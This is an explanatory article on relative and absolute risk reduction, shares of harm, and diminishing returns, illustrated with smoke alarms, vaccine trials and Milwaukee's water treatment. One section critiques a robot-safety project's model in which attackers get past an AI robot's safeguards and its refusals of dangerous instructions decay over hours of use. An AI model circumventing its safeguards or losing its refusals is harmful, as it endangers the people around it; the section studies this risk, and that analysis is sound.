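# Relative and absolute risk reduction: does a shrinking share of harm mean less harm?

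## What are a share, a relative reduction and an absolute reduction?

Relative risk reduction and absolute risk reduction measure how well a defence works. The relative reduction is the fraction of a risk that the defence removes, and the absolute reduction is the amount of risk it removes. Medical researchers use both to report the effects of drugs and vaccines, and the same arithmetic applies to smoke alarms, spam filters, software patches and safety rules. Discussions of risk often also use a share, which is the fraction of all harm that comes from one source. A single change can move these numbers by very different amounts, so an argument that switches between them can reach a false conclusion from true figures.

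In an invented town, 100 people suffer injuries each year, 40 of them in fires. The town installs smoke alarms, which cut fire injuries from 40 to 20, a fall of 50%, and affect nothing else. Total injuries drop from 100 to 80, a fall of 20 injuries, or 20%. Fire's share of injuries drops from 40% (40 of 100) to 25% (20 of 80). A local newspaper could correctly use any of these four figures to describe what the alarms did. It could also correctly report that road accidents and other causes now make up 75% of injuries instead of 60%, although those causes injure as many people as before.

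### Harm, shares and risks

A *defence* is any measure meant to lower harm, such as a vaccine, a filter, a patch or a safety rule. *Total harm* is all the harm from every source in a stated population and period. In the town, it is 100 injuries a year without the alarms and 80 with them. *Target harm* is the part of the total that the defence acts on, which for the alarms is fire injuries. *Residual harm* is the harm that remains with the defence in place. The town has 80 residual injuries a year, 20 of them from fire, so "residual harm" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which count they mean.

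A source's *share of harm* is the harm from that source divided by total harm. When the harm is death, epidemiologists call this share proportionate mortality. In an epidemiology textbook, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) defines it as the deaths from one cause divided by the deaths from all causes. The CDC warns that this is not a mortality rate, because a rate divides by the number of people among whom the deaths occurred.

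In the textbook's American figures for 2003, accidents accounted for 4.3% of all deaths but 21.6% of deaths among people aged 25 to 44. Although the share was five times as large in that age group, the risk of dying in an accident was slightly lower. Dividing accidental deaths by population gives about 33 per 100,000 people aged 25 to 44, and about 36 per 100,000 in the country as a whole. Accidents made up a larger share of younger adults' deaths because younger adults seldom died of heart disease, cancer or stroke.

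A risk, unlike a share, has people in its denominator. In the CDC textbook, risk is the number of new cases during a period divided by the population at the start, which should count only people who could suffer the harm (for ovarian cancer, women). *Baseline risk* is the probability of the harm without the defence. If the town has 10,000 residents and nobody gets hurt twice in a year, the baseline risk of a fire injury is 40 in 10,000, or 0.4% a year.

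*Exposure* is the number of occasions on which harm could occur, such as miles driven, attacks made, users served or, in the town, fires. Harm equals exposure multiplied by the average harm per occasion, so the 40 fire injuries might come from 200 fires, with an average of one injury per five fires. Epidemiologists use the word differently, to mean anything about a person that might bear on whether they fall ill, from a mosquito bite to age or occupation. In one of the textbook's examples, the "exposed" children are the ones who had the vaccine.

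The last basic term, the *counterfactual effect* of a defence, is the hardest to measure. It is the harm that would have occurred without the defence minus the harm that did occur. In the alarm example, where nothing else changed, it is 20 injuries a year. A real town would know that fires hurt 40 people last year and 20 this year, but it would have to estimate how many they would have hurt this year without alarms. The same drop of 20 could mean that the alarms prevented 30 injuries, if a dry summer would have pushed the number up to 50, or only 10, if fires were becoming rarer anyway and would have hurt 30 people.

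### The formulas

With a baseline risk and a risk under the defence, the rest is short arithmetic. For the town of 10,000 it looks like this, first for fire injuries alone and then for injuries of every kind:

| Measure | Formula | Fire injuries | All injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | cases without the defence ÷ people | 0.4% | 1% |
| Risk with the defence | cases with the defence ÷ people | 0.2% | 0.8% |
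| Relative risk reduction | (baseline risk − risk with the defence) ÷ baseline risk | 50% | 20% |
| Absolute risk reduction | baseline risk − risk with the defence | 0.2 percentage points | 0.2 percentage points |
| Number needed to treat | 1 ÷ absolute risk reduction | 500 | 500 |

The alarms prevent the same 20 injuries in both columns, so the absolute reduction is the same. The relative reduction drops from 50% to 20% when the denominator also includes the 60 injuries unrelated to fire. A claim that a defence "cuts harm by half" is therefore incomplete without saying which harms are counted.

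The number needed to treat is one divided by the absolute reduction. It is the average number of people who must receive the defence for one of them to avoid the harm. In the alarm example, 500 residents must have alarms for a year to prevent one injury. Laupacis and colleagues introduced the measure in 1988, according to *Number needed to treat (NNT) in clinical literature*. The number applies to a particular comparison, not to a treatment in general, because it changes with the baseline risk, the length of time and the outcome researchers choose to count.

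Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. Fire's share of the town's injuries fell by 15 percentage points, from 40% to 25%. This is a relative fall of 37.5%, because 15 is 37.5% of 40. A writer who leaves out "points" and says the share fell by 15% misstates the relative change.

Rearranging the formulas shows how the two reductions are connected:

absolute risk reduction = relative risk reduction × baseline risk

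The same relative reduction can mean very different absolute reductions. Root and Smeeth (2017), in *NNTs and NNHs*, give the example of statins, which lower cholesterol and cut the risk of events such as heart attacks by about 20% across a wide range of patients. For someone with a 1% risk of such an event over ten years, a 20% cut lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points, so 500 such people must take the drug for ten years to prevent one event (the number needed to treat). For someone with a 20% risk, the same cut lowers the risk by 4 points, and the number needed to treat is 25. Meder, Wu and Rebitschek (2025), in *Causal analysis of absolute and relative risk reductions*, note that a 50% cut might take a risk from 60% to 30% or from 2% to 1%. They call the first drop substantial and the second possibly negligible in practice.

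### The formulas on a vaccine trial

In 2020 Pfizer and BioNTech randomly assigned volunteers to two doses of either their Covid-19 vaccine or a placebo. In the placebo group 162 of 18,325 people developed Covid-19 with symptoms, and in the vaccine group 8 of 18,198 did. Meder and colleagues use these figures to calculate both the absolute and the relative risk reduction. The baseline risk is 162 ÷ 18,325, or 0.88%, and the risk with the vaccine is 8 ÷ 18,198, or 0.04%. The absolute risk reduction is the difference, 0.84 percentage points. Dividing that difference by the baseline risk gives a relative risk reduction of 95%, which was widely reported as the vaccine's efficacy. Researchers disagree about which measure better guides decisions, but guidelines for reporting trials recommend giving both.

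The number needed to treat, or here to vaccinate, is 1 ÷ 0.0084, which is 119. Olliaro, Torreele and Vaillant (2021) give the same number in *Correction to Lancet Microbe 2021*, where they corrected the one they first printed. *Considerations in Understanding Vaccine Effectiveness* also gives 119, and it writes the absolute reduction as "0.84%". This is common but risky, because a reader who mistook it for a relative reduction would think the vaccine had lowered the risk from 0.88% to about 0.87%.

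Because the trial assigned people at random, the placebo group gives a fair estimate of what would have happened to the vaccine group without the vaccine. A town comparing one year with the next has no such estimate. At the placebo group's risk, the 18,198 people who got the vaccine would have had about 161 cases. They had 8, so the counterfactual effect was about 153 fewer cases. The CDC textbook also describes vaccine efficacy this way, as the percentage reduction from the number of cases expected in the same people without the vaccine.

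The absolute reduction depends more than the relative reduction on which participants researchers count. *Outcome Reporting Bias in COVID-19 mRNA Vaccine Clinical Trials* (Brown, 2021) reports an absolute reduction of 0.7 points and a relative reduction of 95.1% for the same trial. Dividing each group's cases by everyone in it who received an injection, roughly 21,700 people, gives the absolute reduction of 0.7 points, while dividing them by the about 18,000 whose results counted towards the main analysis gives 0.84. The larger denominator lowers both groups' risks by nearly the same proportion, so the relative reduction hardly changes.

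The length of the trial affects the absolute reduction at least as much. The trial counted cases from a week after the second dose, and followed the average participant for less than seven weeks after that point. The absolute reduction of 0.84 points therefore covers only a few weeks in the second half of 2020. If the virus had kept spreading at the same pace and the vaccine had stayed as effective, a longer count would have found more cases in both groups. The absolute reduction would have been larger and the number needed to vaccinate smaller, while the relative reduction would have stayed near 95%.

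An absolute reduction is incomplete without the period it covers, and published research often handles that period incorrectly. *The Number Needed to Treat* (Suissa, 2015) describes a trial of a blood pressure drug in 3,845 very elderly patients. The trial's report gave 94 as the number of patients who must be treated for two years to prevent one stroke, but a calculation that allows properly for patients' different lengths of follow-up gives 63.

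### Three readings of "a shrinking share"

When people say that a defence has left "a shrinking share" of some harm, they can mean any of three things.

They may mean the target's share of total harm. In the town, fire's share of injuries fell from 40% to 25%. Proportionate mortality is the same kind of measure for causes of death. The denominator is the harm from every source, including sources the defence doesn't affect.

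A share can also mean the fraction of attacks, or of cases, that get past a defence. A bank may use it this way when it announces that its filter used to let through 10 of every 100 fraudulent payments and now lets through 5. The denominator includes the payments that the filter stopped, which did no harm. If every attack that gets through does the same damage, this share is 1 minus the relative risk reduction. In the vaccine trial, it was 8 out of an expected 161 cases, or about 5%.

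This second kind of share is easy to calculate from the wrong denominator. The CDC textbook describes a 2002 outbreak of chickenpox among Oregon schoolchildren, in which 18 of 152 vaccinated children and 3 of 7 unvaccinated children caught the disease. At the unvaccinated children's risk, about 65 of the 152 would have fallen ill. The 18 who did are 28% of that number, so the vaccine's relative risk reduction was 72%. (With only seven unvaccinated children to estimate the baseline risk from, the true figure could be quite different.) Dividing the 18 by all 21 cases instead gives 86%, which can make the vaccine look like a failure but mostly reflects how few children had gone without it.

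Engineers who improve a defence step by step may be thinking of another quantity, the share of the remaining harm that each improvement removes. Suppose the town's alarms prevent 50% of fire injuries, sprinklers then prevent 20% of those that remain, and a rule on flammable furniture prevents 10% of those still left. Each percentage is a relative risk reduction, but each has a different baseline because each measure starts from the harm that the earlier ones left.

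All three shares can shrink, and people describe them in the same words. But they have different denominators, so you have to work out separately for each whether total harm has fallen.

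## If the harm a defence targets becomes a smaller share of the whole, has the whole fallen?

A falling share shows that target harm has shrunk in proportion to the harm from everything else. This can happen because the defence worked, because other harms grew, or because everything grew and the other harms grew faster. The total depends on the amounts, since it is a sum:

total harm = target harm + the rest

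Total harm falls only if the targeted harm falls by more than other harm rises. In the invented town, smoke alarms cut fire injuries from 40 to 20 a year, so total injuries fall as long as other injuries rise by fewer than 20. The table shows the town before the alarms and three possible outcomes for the following year.

| | Fire injuries | Other injuries | Total injuries | Fire's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
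| Before the alarms | 40 | 60 | 100 | 40% |
| Other injuries stay the same | 20 | 60 | 80 | 25% |
| Other injuries rise by half | 20 | 90 | 110 | 18% |
| Fire injuries rise and other injuries rise faster | 50 | 150 | 200 | 25% |

Fire's share ends up below 40% in every case, but the total falls only when other injuries stay the same. The share can be 25% whether there are 80 injuries in total or 200.

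Dividing the harm a defence targets by its share gives the total harm, so 20 fire injuries at a share of 25% mean 80 injuries in all, and 50 fire injuries at the same share mean 200. If other harm stays constant, a falling share is enough to show that the total has fallen, because the share can then fall only if the targeted harm falls, which lowers the total too. Anyone who infers a smaller total from a smaller share alone needs to assume that other harm stayed constant.

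A rising total doesn't show that the alarms failed, either. If they still halve fire injuries in the year with 200 injuries, the town would have had 100 fire injuries without them instead of 50, and 250 injuries in all.

### Shares of deaths and risks of dying

Mistaking a cause's share of deaths for the risk of dying from it is sometimes called the proportionate mortality fallacy. A reader could make this mistake with the CDC's figures for accidents among younger adults, or with an invented example in the textbook *Gordis Epidemiology*. In that example, heart disease kills 3 people per 1,000 a year in each of two communities, but it causes 10% of deaths in one and 20% in the other because the second community's overall death rate is half as high.

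People can make the same mistake when comparing two dates. In another of the textbook's examples, deaths from heart disease double from 40 to 80 per 1,000 people, while deaths from cancer and from all other causes each stay at 20. Cancer's share of deaths drops from 25% to 16.7%, although cancer kills as many people as before and total deaths rise from 80 to 120 per 1,000. A health ministry that had just launched an ineffective cancer programme could cite the smaller share as evidence that the programme worked.

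Cancer's share of deaths among older Americans has risen even though the country's cancer death rate has fallen. According to *Gordis Epidemiology*, cancer caused 18% of deaths among people aged 65 and over in 1975 and 21% in 2018, while heart disease's share fell from 44% to 25%. Michigan State University's *KIN240 Handout 4* puts the fall in the country's death rates at over 30% for cancer and over 70% for cardiovascular disease, the group that includes heart disease. Cancer's share rose because deaths from heart disease fell faster. Together, cardiovascular disease and cancer still account for 48.4% of American deaths, a figure that on its own would reveal little about the progress against either.

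Shares do let us compare causes at the same date. Among older Americans, heart disease caused about 2.4 deaths for each death from cancer in 1975, and about 1.2 in 2018. To turn shares into death rates, you need the rate for at least one cause. As a rough illustration, suppose cancer's death rate among older people fell by 30% between those two years. (The university's figures are not specific to that age group.) Dividing by the change in cancer's share then implies that the death rate from all causes fell by about 40%, and the rate from heart disease by about 66%.

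Shares of deaths always add up to 100%, so when one cause's share falls, at least one other cause's share must rise. People saved from one cause also later die of another, a complication that applies to harms that can happen only once, such as death.

Researchers who use shares of deaths despite these problems often do so because they lack a population count. Teaching material from the University of Pittsburgh recommends the measure for preliminary work in occupational studies, where a researcher may, for example, have the death certificates of a factory's former workers but not know how many people worked there.

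### The ceiling on what one defence can remove

A share is more informative about what a defence could achieve. If the defence leaves the rest alone, its effect on total harm is:

relative reduction in total harm = target's initial share × relative reduction in target harm

Fire initially caused 40% of the town's injuries and the alarms prevented half of those, so total injuries fell by 20%. Even perfect alarms would have cut the total by only 40%, from 100 to 60. A defence therefore can't reduce total harm by more than its target's initial share.

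Programmers call this arithmetic Amdahl's law, after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, who presented the argument in 1967. Suppose a program takes 100 seconds to run and spends 40 of them on one task. Doubling the task's speed cuts the running time to 80 seconds. Even if the task took no time, the program would still take 60 seconds, so speeding up that task alone can't make the program more than 1.67 times as fast (100 ÷ 60). Doubling the task's speed also lowers its share of the running time from 40% to 25%. The rest of the program then makes up 75% of the running time instead of 60%, but it still takes 60 seconds.

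The ceiling depends on how much other harm there is at the time. If the town had first cut its other injuries from 60 to 10, fire would have caused 40 of the remaining 50, or 80%. The same alarms would still have prevented 20 injuries, but total injuries would have fallen by 40%, from 50 to 30. We therefore can't tell from a low ceiling how many people a defence protects.

It also depends on the defence having no effect outside its target. If the alarms made people check their heaters, and so prevented some carbon monoxide poisonings, total injuries could fall by more than fire's share.

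### The "Safety Improvement Paradox"

Failure-First, a research project on the safety of AI-driven robots, applies the same arithmetic to robots that take instructions from people. Such a robot can do harm in two ways. An attacker may get past its safeguards and make it do something dangerous, or an ordinary user may give it an innocent instruction that is dangerous in the circumstances, such as telling a robotic forklift to reverse when someone is standing behind it.

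The calculation starts from inputs that Failure-First chose in an earlier report:

- Attackers try once in every 100 hours of operation, and 10% of attempts succeed. This gives 0.001 harmful events an hour.
- Users give 60 instructions an hour, of which 1% are dangerous in context, and the robot fails to refuse 10% of the dangerous ones. This gives 0.06 harmful events an hour.

Accidental harm is thus 60 times as large as harm from attacks, or 60 units to 1. If better defences cut the success rate of attacks from 10% to 0.1%, harm from attacks falls from 1 unit to 0.01. Total harm falls by 1.6%, from 61 units to 60.01. Stopping every attack would do hardly any better, because attacks caused only 1 of the original 61 units. Failure-First calls this the Safety Improvement Paradox.

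The low ceiling does follow from the inputs, and so does the rise in accidents' share of all harm from 98.4% to 99.98%. The ratio of accidental harm to attack harm rises from 60 to 6,000, and it would grow without limit as the success rate of attacks approached zero.

Accidental harm stays at 60 units after the improvement, and the ratio rises only because its denominator shrinks. Failure-First writes that people who work on defences against attacks are, in a narrow sense, "making the problem worse in relative terms". This is easy to misread, since no harm in the example has increased. The project acknowledges elsewhere in the same report that the absolute risk from attacks still falls.

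Accidental harm does grow in the Failure-First model, but it would grow whether or not defences against attacks improved. The model assumes that a robot gets worse at refusing dangerous instructions the longer it runs. Over five hours, its refusal rate falls from 90% to about 33%, and accidental harm rises from 0.06 to about 0.40 events an hour.

The 1.6% figure is only as reliable as its inputs, and Failure-First describes the result as "a model, not a measurement". A later Failure-First report looked for evidence on the inputs in warehouse operations, mining, injury records and studies of human error, but found no direct measurement of any of them for the kind of robot in question. The evidence was weakest for the frequency of attacks, where the report had only distant comparisons such as cyberattacks on industrial systems and shoplifting.

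The later report's summary gives a range of about 1.5 to 18,000 for the ratio of accidental harm to attack harm, but its worked cases range from 0.005 to 300,000. The table lists five ratios from the project and adds the ceiling each one implies, which is 1 ÷ (1 + ratio).

| Setting | Accidental harm ÷ attack harm | Most that defences against attacks could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Little-used robot under sustained, skilled attack | 0.005 | 99.5% |
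| Mine, one attack per 100 hours | 5 | 17% |
| Original inputs | 60 | 1.6% |
| Warehouse, one attack per 1,000 hours | 600 | 0.17% |
| Busy warehouse, one attack per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 0.0003% |

Failure-First regards the first setting as military and concludes that accidents cause more harm than attacks in nearly all civilian use. This may well be right, but the evidence is thin. One of its own estimates, from American injury records, implies that about 1 instruction in 7 million is dangerous, whereas the model assumes 1 in 100. The project gave that estimate little weight because it comes from older industrial robots that work in cages and have mature safety systems. With that estimate, the original formula would attribute almost all the harm to attacks.

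Failure-First also applies its 1.6% ceiling too broadly, to any robot that receives dangerous ordinary instructions more often than attacks. If dangerous instructions were only slightly more common than attacks, and 10% of each got through, attacks would cause nearly half of the harm and the ceiling would be nearly 50%. For the ceiling to be 1.6%, dangerous instructions would have to be about 60 times as common as attacks.

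The earlier report makes a similar mistake. To show that its conclusion holds under very cautious assumptions, Failure-First considers a robot that gets one instruction an hour, with 0.1% of instructions being dangerous. Accidental harm then starts at a tenth of the harm from attacks. The project expects accidental harm to overtake attack harm as the robot's refusals wear off, but under its own formula the two would only become equal, even if the robot refused nothing.

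The ratio also leaves out severity, as Failure-First acknowledges. A dented shelf counts the same as a death. The original inputs imply that each robot carries out a dangerous instruction about once every 17 hours, so most of these events would presumably have to be minor for anyone to keep using the robots. An attacker, by contrast, may try to do as much damage as possible. If the average successful attack did 60 times as much damage as the average accident, the two sources would do equal harm. Cutting attack success from 10% to 0.1% would then reduce total harm by 49.5% instead of 1.6%.

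The two sources may also overlap. Failure-First notes that an attacker might deliberately create dangerous surroundings, so that a later innocent instruction causes an injury. In the model, that injury would count as an accident, although a defence against attackers might have prevented it. The true ceiling on what such a defence could prevent would then be higher than the attackers' apparent share.

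Even if the 1.6% is right for today's robots, it would rise if accident prevention improved. If accidental harm fell from 60 units to 1, attacks would cause half of the remaining harm. Failure-First recommends dividing research effort in proportion to expected harm, which raises the separate question of whether to base decisions on relative or absolute reductions.

### When most of the remaining cases are among the protected

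A rise in the share of cases that occur in vaccinated people can look alarming even as total cases fall. Suppose a disease would cause 100 cases if nobody were vaccinated, and the vaccine has 90% efficacy. The first two rows of the table show what happens when coverage (the proportion of people vaccinated) rises from 50% to 95%.

| Coverage | Efficacy | Cases among the unvaccinated | Cases among the vaccinated | All cases | Vaccinated share of cases |
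|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 50 | 5 | 55 | 9% |
| 95% | 90% | 5 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 66% |
| 95% | 80% | 5 | 19 | 24 | 79% |

Higher coverage removes 45 cases among the unvaccinated and adds 4.5 among the vaccinated, because the vaccine can now fail in almost twice as many people. Once coverage passes about 91%, vaccinated people make up most of the cases. At 100% coverage, every case is in a vaccinated person, and the total is at its lowest, 10 cases. The calculation assumes that an unvaccinated person's risk stays the same. With an infectious disease, wider vaccination would usually slow the spread, so the real fall would be larger.

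The vaccinated share of cases can also rise because the vaccine works less well. In the last row, efficacy drops from 90% to 80% while coverage stays at 95%. The share rises from 66% to 79%, and this time total cases rise too, from 14.5 to 24.

The general formula for the share is:

vaccinated share of cases = coverage × (1 − efficacy) ÷ (1 − coverage × efficacy)

The top of the fraction is cases among vaccinated people and the bottom is all cases, both as fractions of the cases that would occur without the vaccine. Epidemiologists can also use the formula in reverse to estimate coverage from the vaccinated share of cases. *Measles Vaccination Coverage and Cases among Vaccinated Persons* does this assuming a vaccine effectiveness of 99% and finds good agreement with real data, but warns that a lower effectiveness would change the estimates. At 95% coverage, for example, the formula gives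 a vaccinated share of 16% if the vaccine is 99% effective and 49% if it is 95% effective. Unvaccinated people may also live close together and infect one another, in which case the estimate describes their community more than the general population.

*Monitoring Incidence of COVID-19 Cases, Hospitalizations, and Deaths, by Vaccination Status* (Scobie, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) tracked adults in 13 American states, counties and cities through official records. Between 4 April and 17 July 2021, full vaccination coverage there rose from 19% to 54%. Over the same period, the Delta variant rose from under 1% of sampled infections to 90%, so the researchers split the data at the point when Delta became the majority. The rates in the table are weekly averages, adjusted for age.

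| | 4 April to 19 June | 20 June to 17 July |
|---|---|---|
| Fully vaccinated people's share of cases | 5% | 18% |
| Fully vaccinated people's share of deaths | 8% | 16% |
| Cases per 100,000 fully vaccinated people | 10.1 | 19.4 |
| Cases per 100,000 other people | 112.3 | 89.1 |
| Deaths per 100,000 fully vaccinated people | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Deaths per 100,000 other people | 1.6 | 1.1 |

Vaccinated people's share of cases more than tripled and their share of deaths doubled, but average harm fell. With the two groups weighted by size, weekly cases per 100,000 adults fell from roughly 74 in the first period to 52 in the second, and weekly deaths fell from about 1.0 to 0.6. Other things besides vaccination changed between the two periods, so these falls don't measure the effect of vaccination. The averages also don't show that a new wave was under way by the second period, with case rates rising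 from week to week in both groups.

The share rose partly because more people had the vaccine, which was good news. But Scobie and colleagues calculated that if the vaccine had stayed 90% effective, fully vaccinated people should have made up about 6% of cases in the first period and 10% in the second. The actual share in the second period was 18%, which matches an effectiveness of 80% in the formula, so the vaccine also seemed to have become worse at preventing infection. The researchers prefer to monitor the ratio between the two groups' case rates, which relates directly to effectiveness. It fell from 11.1 to 4.6.

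In the first period, vaccinated people made up a larger share of deaths (8%) than of cases (5%), although the vaccines protected better against death than against infection. Age probably explains this, because older people were more likely both to be vaccinated and to die if infected.

By April 2022, most American adults dying of Covid-19 were vaccinated. In *Why Do Vaccinated People Represent Most COVID-19 Deaths Right Now?*, Cox, Amin and colleagues (2022) put the vaccinated share of deaths at about 3 in 10 in the autumn of 2021, 4 in 10 in January 2022 and 6 in 10 from April to August. The monthly figures Cox gave the fact-checking site PolitiFact peaked at 62% in May and June. One reason was that vaccinated people far outnumbered unvaccinated people.

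The gap in death rates between unvaccinated and vaccinated people had also narrowed. Johnson, Linde and colleagues compared records from 24 American jurisdictions in *COVID-19 Incidence and Mortality Among Unvaccinated and Vaccinated Persons Aged ≥12 Years*. In late 2021, unvaccinated people died of Covid-19 at 16.2 times the rate of people who had received the original vaccines. From the spring of 2022, the ratio was about 5.3. The vaccinated group's death rate was therefore still 81% lower, even though that group now accounted for most of the deaths.

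Treating the vaccinated majority among the dead as evidence against the vaccine is the base rate fallacy. As with the Oregon chickenpox figures, it ignores how much larger one group is than the other. Our World in Data's *How do death rates from COVID-19 differ between people who are vaccinated* (2021) gives an invented example in which five of 50 vaccinated people die, a death rate of 10%, and five of 10 unvaccinated people die, a rate of 50%. If the vaccine is the only difference between the groups, 30 of the 60 people would have died without it, instead of 10.

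In real populations, vaccination is seldom the only difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated people. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) found in *Deaths involving COVID-19 by vaccination status, England* (2021) that the age-adjusted death rate from Covid-19 between January and October 2021 was 96% lower among people at least three weeks past their second dose than among unvaccinated people. It cautioned that this was not a measure of vaccine effectiveness, because the groups also differed in other ways, especially in their underlying health. The vaccinated group's death rate from causes other than Covid-19 was also 46% lower, which a Covid-19 vaccine is unlikely to have caused. If better health had lowered the group's Covid-19 death rate by the same 46%, the vaccine would still have had to cut the remaining risk by about 93% to produce the difference the ONS found.

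## Can each improvement do less than the last and harm still keep falling?

Harm can keep falling even if each improvement does less than the last, as long as each one removes something. In the invented town, the alarms, the sprinklers and the rule on flammable furniture would cut fire injuries from 40 a year to 20, then to 16 and then to 14.4. Each measure prevents fewer injuries than the one before (20, then 4, then 1.6) and removes a smaller fraction of what remains (50%, then 20%, then 10%), but injuries fall every time. Shrinking returns affect how fast harm falls and can determine whether it approaches zero or levels off above zero.

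### Three kinds of returns

An improvement has *diminishing absolute returns* if it prevents fewer cases than the last one did. It has *diminishing relative returns* if it removes a smaller fraction of the remaining harm than the last one did. It has *negative returns* if it increases harm. The town's sprinklers and furniture rule have diminishing returns of both kinds. If the town then required people to keep their windows locked to limit the air reaching a fire, the rule might trap more people than it protected, in which case its return would be negative.

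Suppose a defence starts with 1,000 cases of harm a year, and each improvement halves what is left:

1,000 → 500 → 250 → 125

The relative return is 50% every time, while the absolute return shrinks from 500 cases to 250 and then 125. Each improvement is as effective as the first, but prevents fewer cases because fewer remain. The shrinking number of cases prevented therefore doesn't mean the engineers are running out of good ideas. After ten improvements, about one case a year remains.

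To keep preventing 250 cases each time, improvements would need a rising relative return, from 25% of 1,000 cases to 33% of 750, 50% of 500 and 100% of the last 250. Diminishing absolute returns are therefore normal for a defence that is working well. Diminishing relative returns are a stronger sign that improvements are getting weaker. They guarantee diminishing absolute returns, because each improvement removes a smaller fraction of fewer cases.

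All of these examples hold exposure constant. If the number of attacks grows, total harm can rise even while the defence improves.

### Milwaukee's water

In the spring of 1993, poor filtration at one of Milwaukee's two water treatment plants let through *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite that causes diarrhoea. In *Costs of Illness in the 1993 Waterborne Cryptosporidium Outbreak, Milwaukee, Wisconsin*, Corso, Kramer and colleagues (2003) report an estimate that 403,000 people fell ill, a quarter of the area's population. They put the cost of medical care and lost work at $96.2 million.

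The city responded with an $89 million programme of improvements. *Proportion Dominance* (Bartels, 2006) reports that treatment had removed about 99% of the parasite at the time of the outbreak, and that the programme was meant, among other things, to raise this to 99.999%. That is a gain of 0.999 percentage points, but it would cut the number of parasites getting through by 99.9%, from 10,000 to 10 for every million in the untreated water.

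Water engineers often measure treatment in "logs", each a tenfold cut. Removing 99% is a 2-log reduction and removing 99.999% is a 5-log reduction, so the improvement equals three more tenfold cuts. The city didn't make the improvement in these steps, but they make the arithmetic easier to see.

| Removal rate | Parasites left per million | Gain in removal rate | Relative cut in what remained |
|---|---|---|---|
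| 99% | 10,000 | | |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 0.9 points | 90% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 0.09 points | 90% |
| 99.999% | 10 | 0.009 points | 90% |

Bartels calls the absolute improvement quite small, which is true of the removal rate. But people get ill from the parasites that remain after treatment, so the number of illnesses prevented depends on how many parasites the lake water contains. Removing another 9,990 parasites per million might prevent almost no illness in a year when the lake has few parasites and a great deal in a year like 1993.

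The cost is better documented than the removal rates. Milwaukee Water Works' *Water Quality Assurances in Milwaukee* lists $11 million for a longer intake pipe, $51 million for ozone disinfection and $27 million for rebuilt filters, a total of $89 million from 1993 to 1998. It gives no removal rates. Bartels got those from the utility's superintendent in a 2004 personal communication, and notes that the 99% figure was an estimate from after the outbreak.

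The 99% probably doesn't describe the plant at its worst, either. Reynolds (2018) explains in *On Tap* that the old treatment couldn't achieve the necessary log reductions when the water was heavily contaminated. The improvement on the days that mattered most may therefore have been larger than the two percentages suggest.

The $89 million also paid for a longer intake pipe, which draws water from further out in Lake Michigan, away from the polluted harbour. If this halved the number of parasites entering the plant, it would halve the number reaching people's taps, even if the removal rate stayed the same.

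Tests since the outbreak are encouraging but can't confirm the 99.999%. By 2013, laboratories had found the parasite in 36 of about 900 samples of untreated water and in ten of about 900 samples of treated water, most recently in 1999, the year after ozone became the main disinfectant at both plants. With so few detections, nobody could distinguish a removal rate of 99.9% from one of 99.999%. The routine test also doesn't distinguish living parasites from dead ones, so it can't show how many the ozone killed.

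Reynolds notes that ozone produces bromate, a possible human carcinogen that water treatment plants have to keep within a legal limit. Once few parasites survive, raising the ozone dose might cause more harm through bromate than it prevents by killing the rest.

### When relative returns shrink too

Each step in the Milwaukee table removes 90% of what is left. Many real improvements remove a smaller share each time, as the town's did. Whether harm can still approach zero depends on how quickly that share shrinks, as two invented series of improvements show.

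In the first, the improvements remove a half, a third, a quarter and so on of the harm that remains. The k-th improvement removes 1/(k + 1) and leaves k/(k + 1). After n improvements, the fraction of the original harm left is:

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1)

Everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. A tenth of the original harm remains after nine improvements, and a hundredth remains after 99. With enough improvements, harm falls below any level above zero.

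In the second series, the improvements remove a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on. The k-th removes 1/(k + 1)², which leaves:

1 − 1/(k + 1)² = k(k + 2)/(k + 1)² = k/(k + 1) × (k + 2)/(k + 1)

Multiplying the first factors together gives 1/(n + 1), as before. The second factors are 3/2 × 4/3 × … × (n + 2)/(n + 1), which cancel to (n + 2)/2. The fraction of harm left is therefore:

(n + 2)/(2(n + 1)) = 1/2 + 1/(2(n + 1))

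The last term shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, so more than half of the harm always remains. The table starts each series at 1,000 cases and includes repeated halving for comparison.

| Fraction each improvement removes | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 10 | After 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 every time | 500 | 250 | 125 | 1 | almost 0 | 0 |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | 500 | 333 | 250 | 91 | 10 | 0 |
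| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … | 750 | 667 | 625 | 545 | 505 | 500 |

A general condition separates the series that approach zero from those that don't. If the improvements remove fractions f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, each less than 1, the harm left after n of them is:

initial harm × (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)

This approaches zero if and only if the sum f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + … grows without limit (diverges).

One half of the proof uses the fact that 1 − f is never greater than e^(−f), where e is about 2.718. The fraction of harm left is therefore at most e^(−sum), which approaches zero if the sum grows without limit.

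The other half uses the fact that successive cuts never remove more than their sum. For example, cutting harm by 10% and then cutting the rest by 5% removes 14.5% in total, not 15%. If the fractions have a finite sum, then after some point the remaining fractions add up to less than a half. The improvements after that point together remove less than half of the harm that was left, so harm can't approach zero.

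The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … eventually passes any number, because 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four terms, the eight after those, and so on. The sum 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … never exceeds about 0.645.

In the town, 14.4 fire injuries a year remain after the furniture rule. If further measures removed 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on of the remaining injuries, those percentages would add up to 10%. The town would always have at least 90% of the 14.4 injuries, or about 13 a year, however many measures it adopted. If every further measure instead removed 10% of the remaining injuries, the number would approach zero.

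No one makes infinitely many improvements, and the first few results don't show which series a defence is following. Speed often matters more than the limit. Going from a tenth of the original harm to a hundredth takes three or four improvements if each one halves the remaining harm, but 90 if the improvements, starting with the first, remove a half, a third, a quarter and so on of what remains. A sensible organisation may decide long before the 90th that the next one isn't worth its cost.

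### Layers of defence

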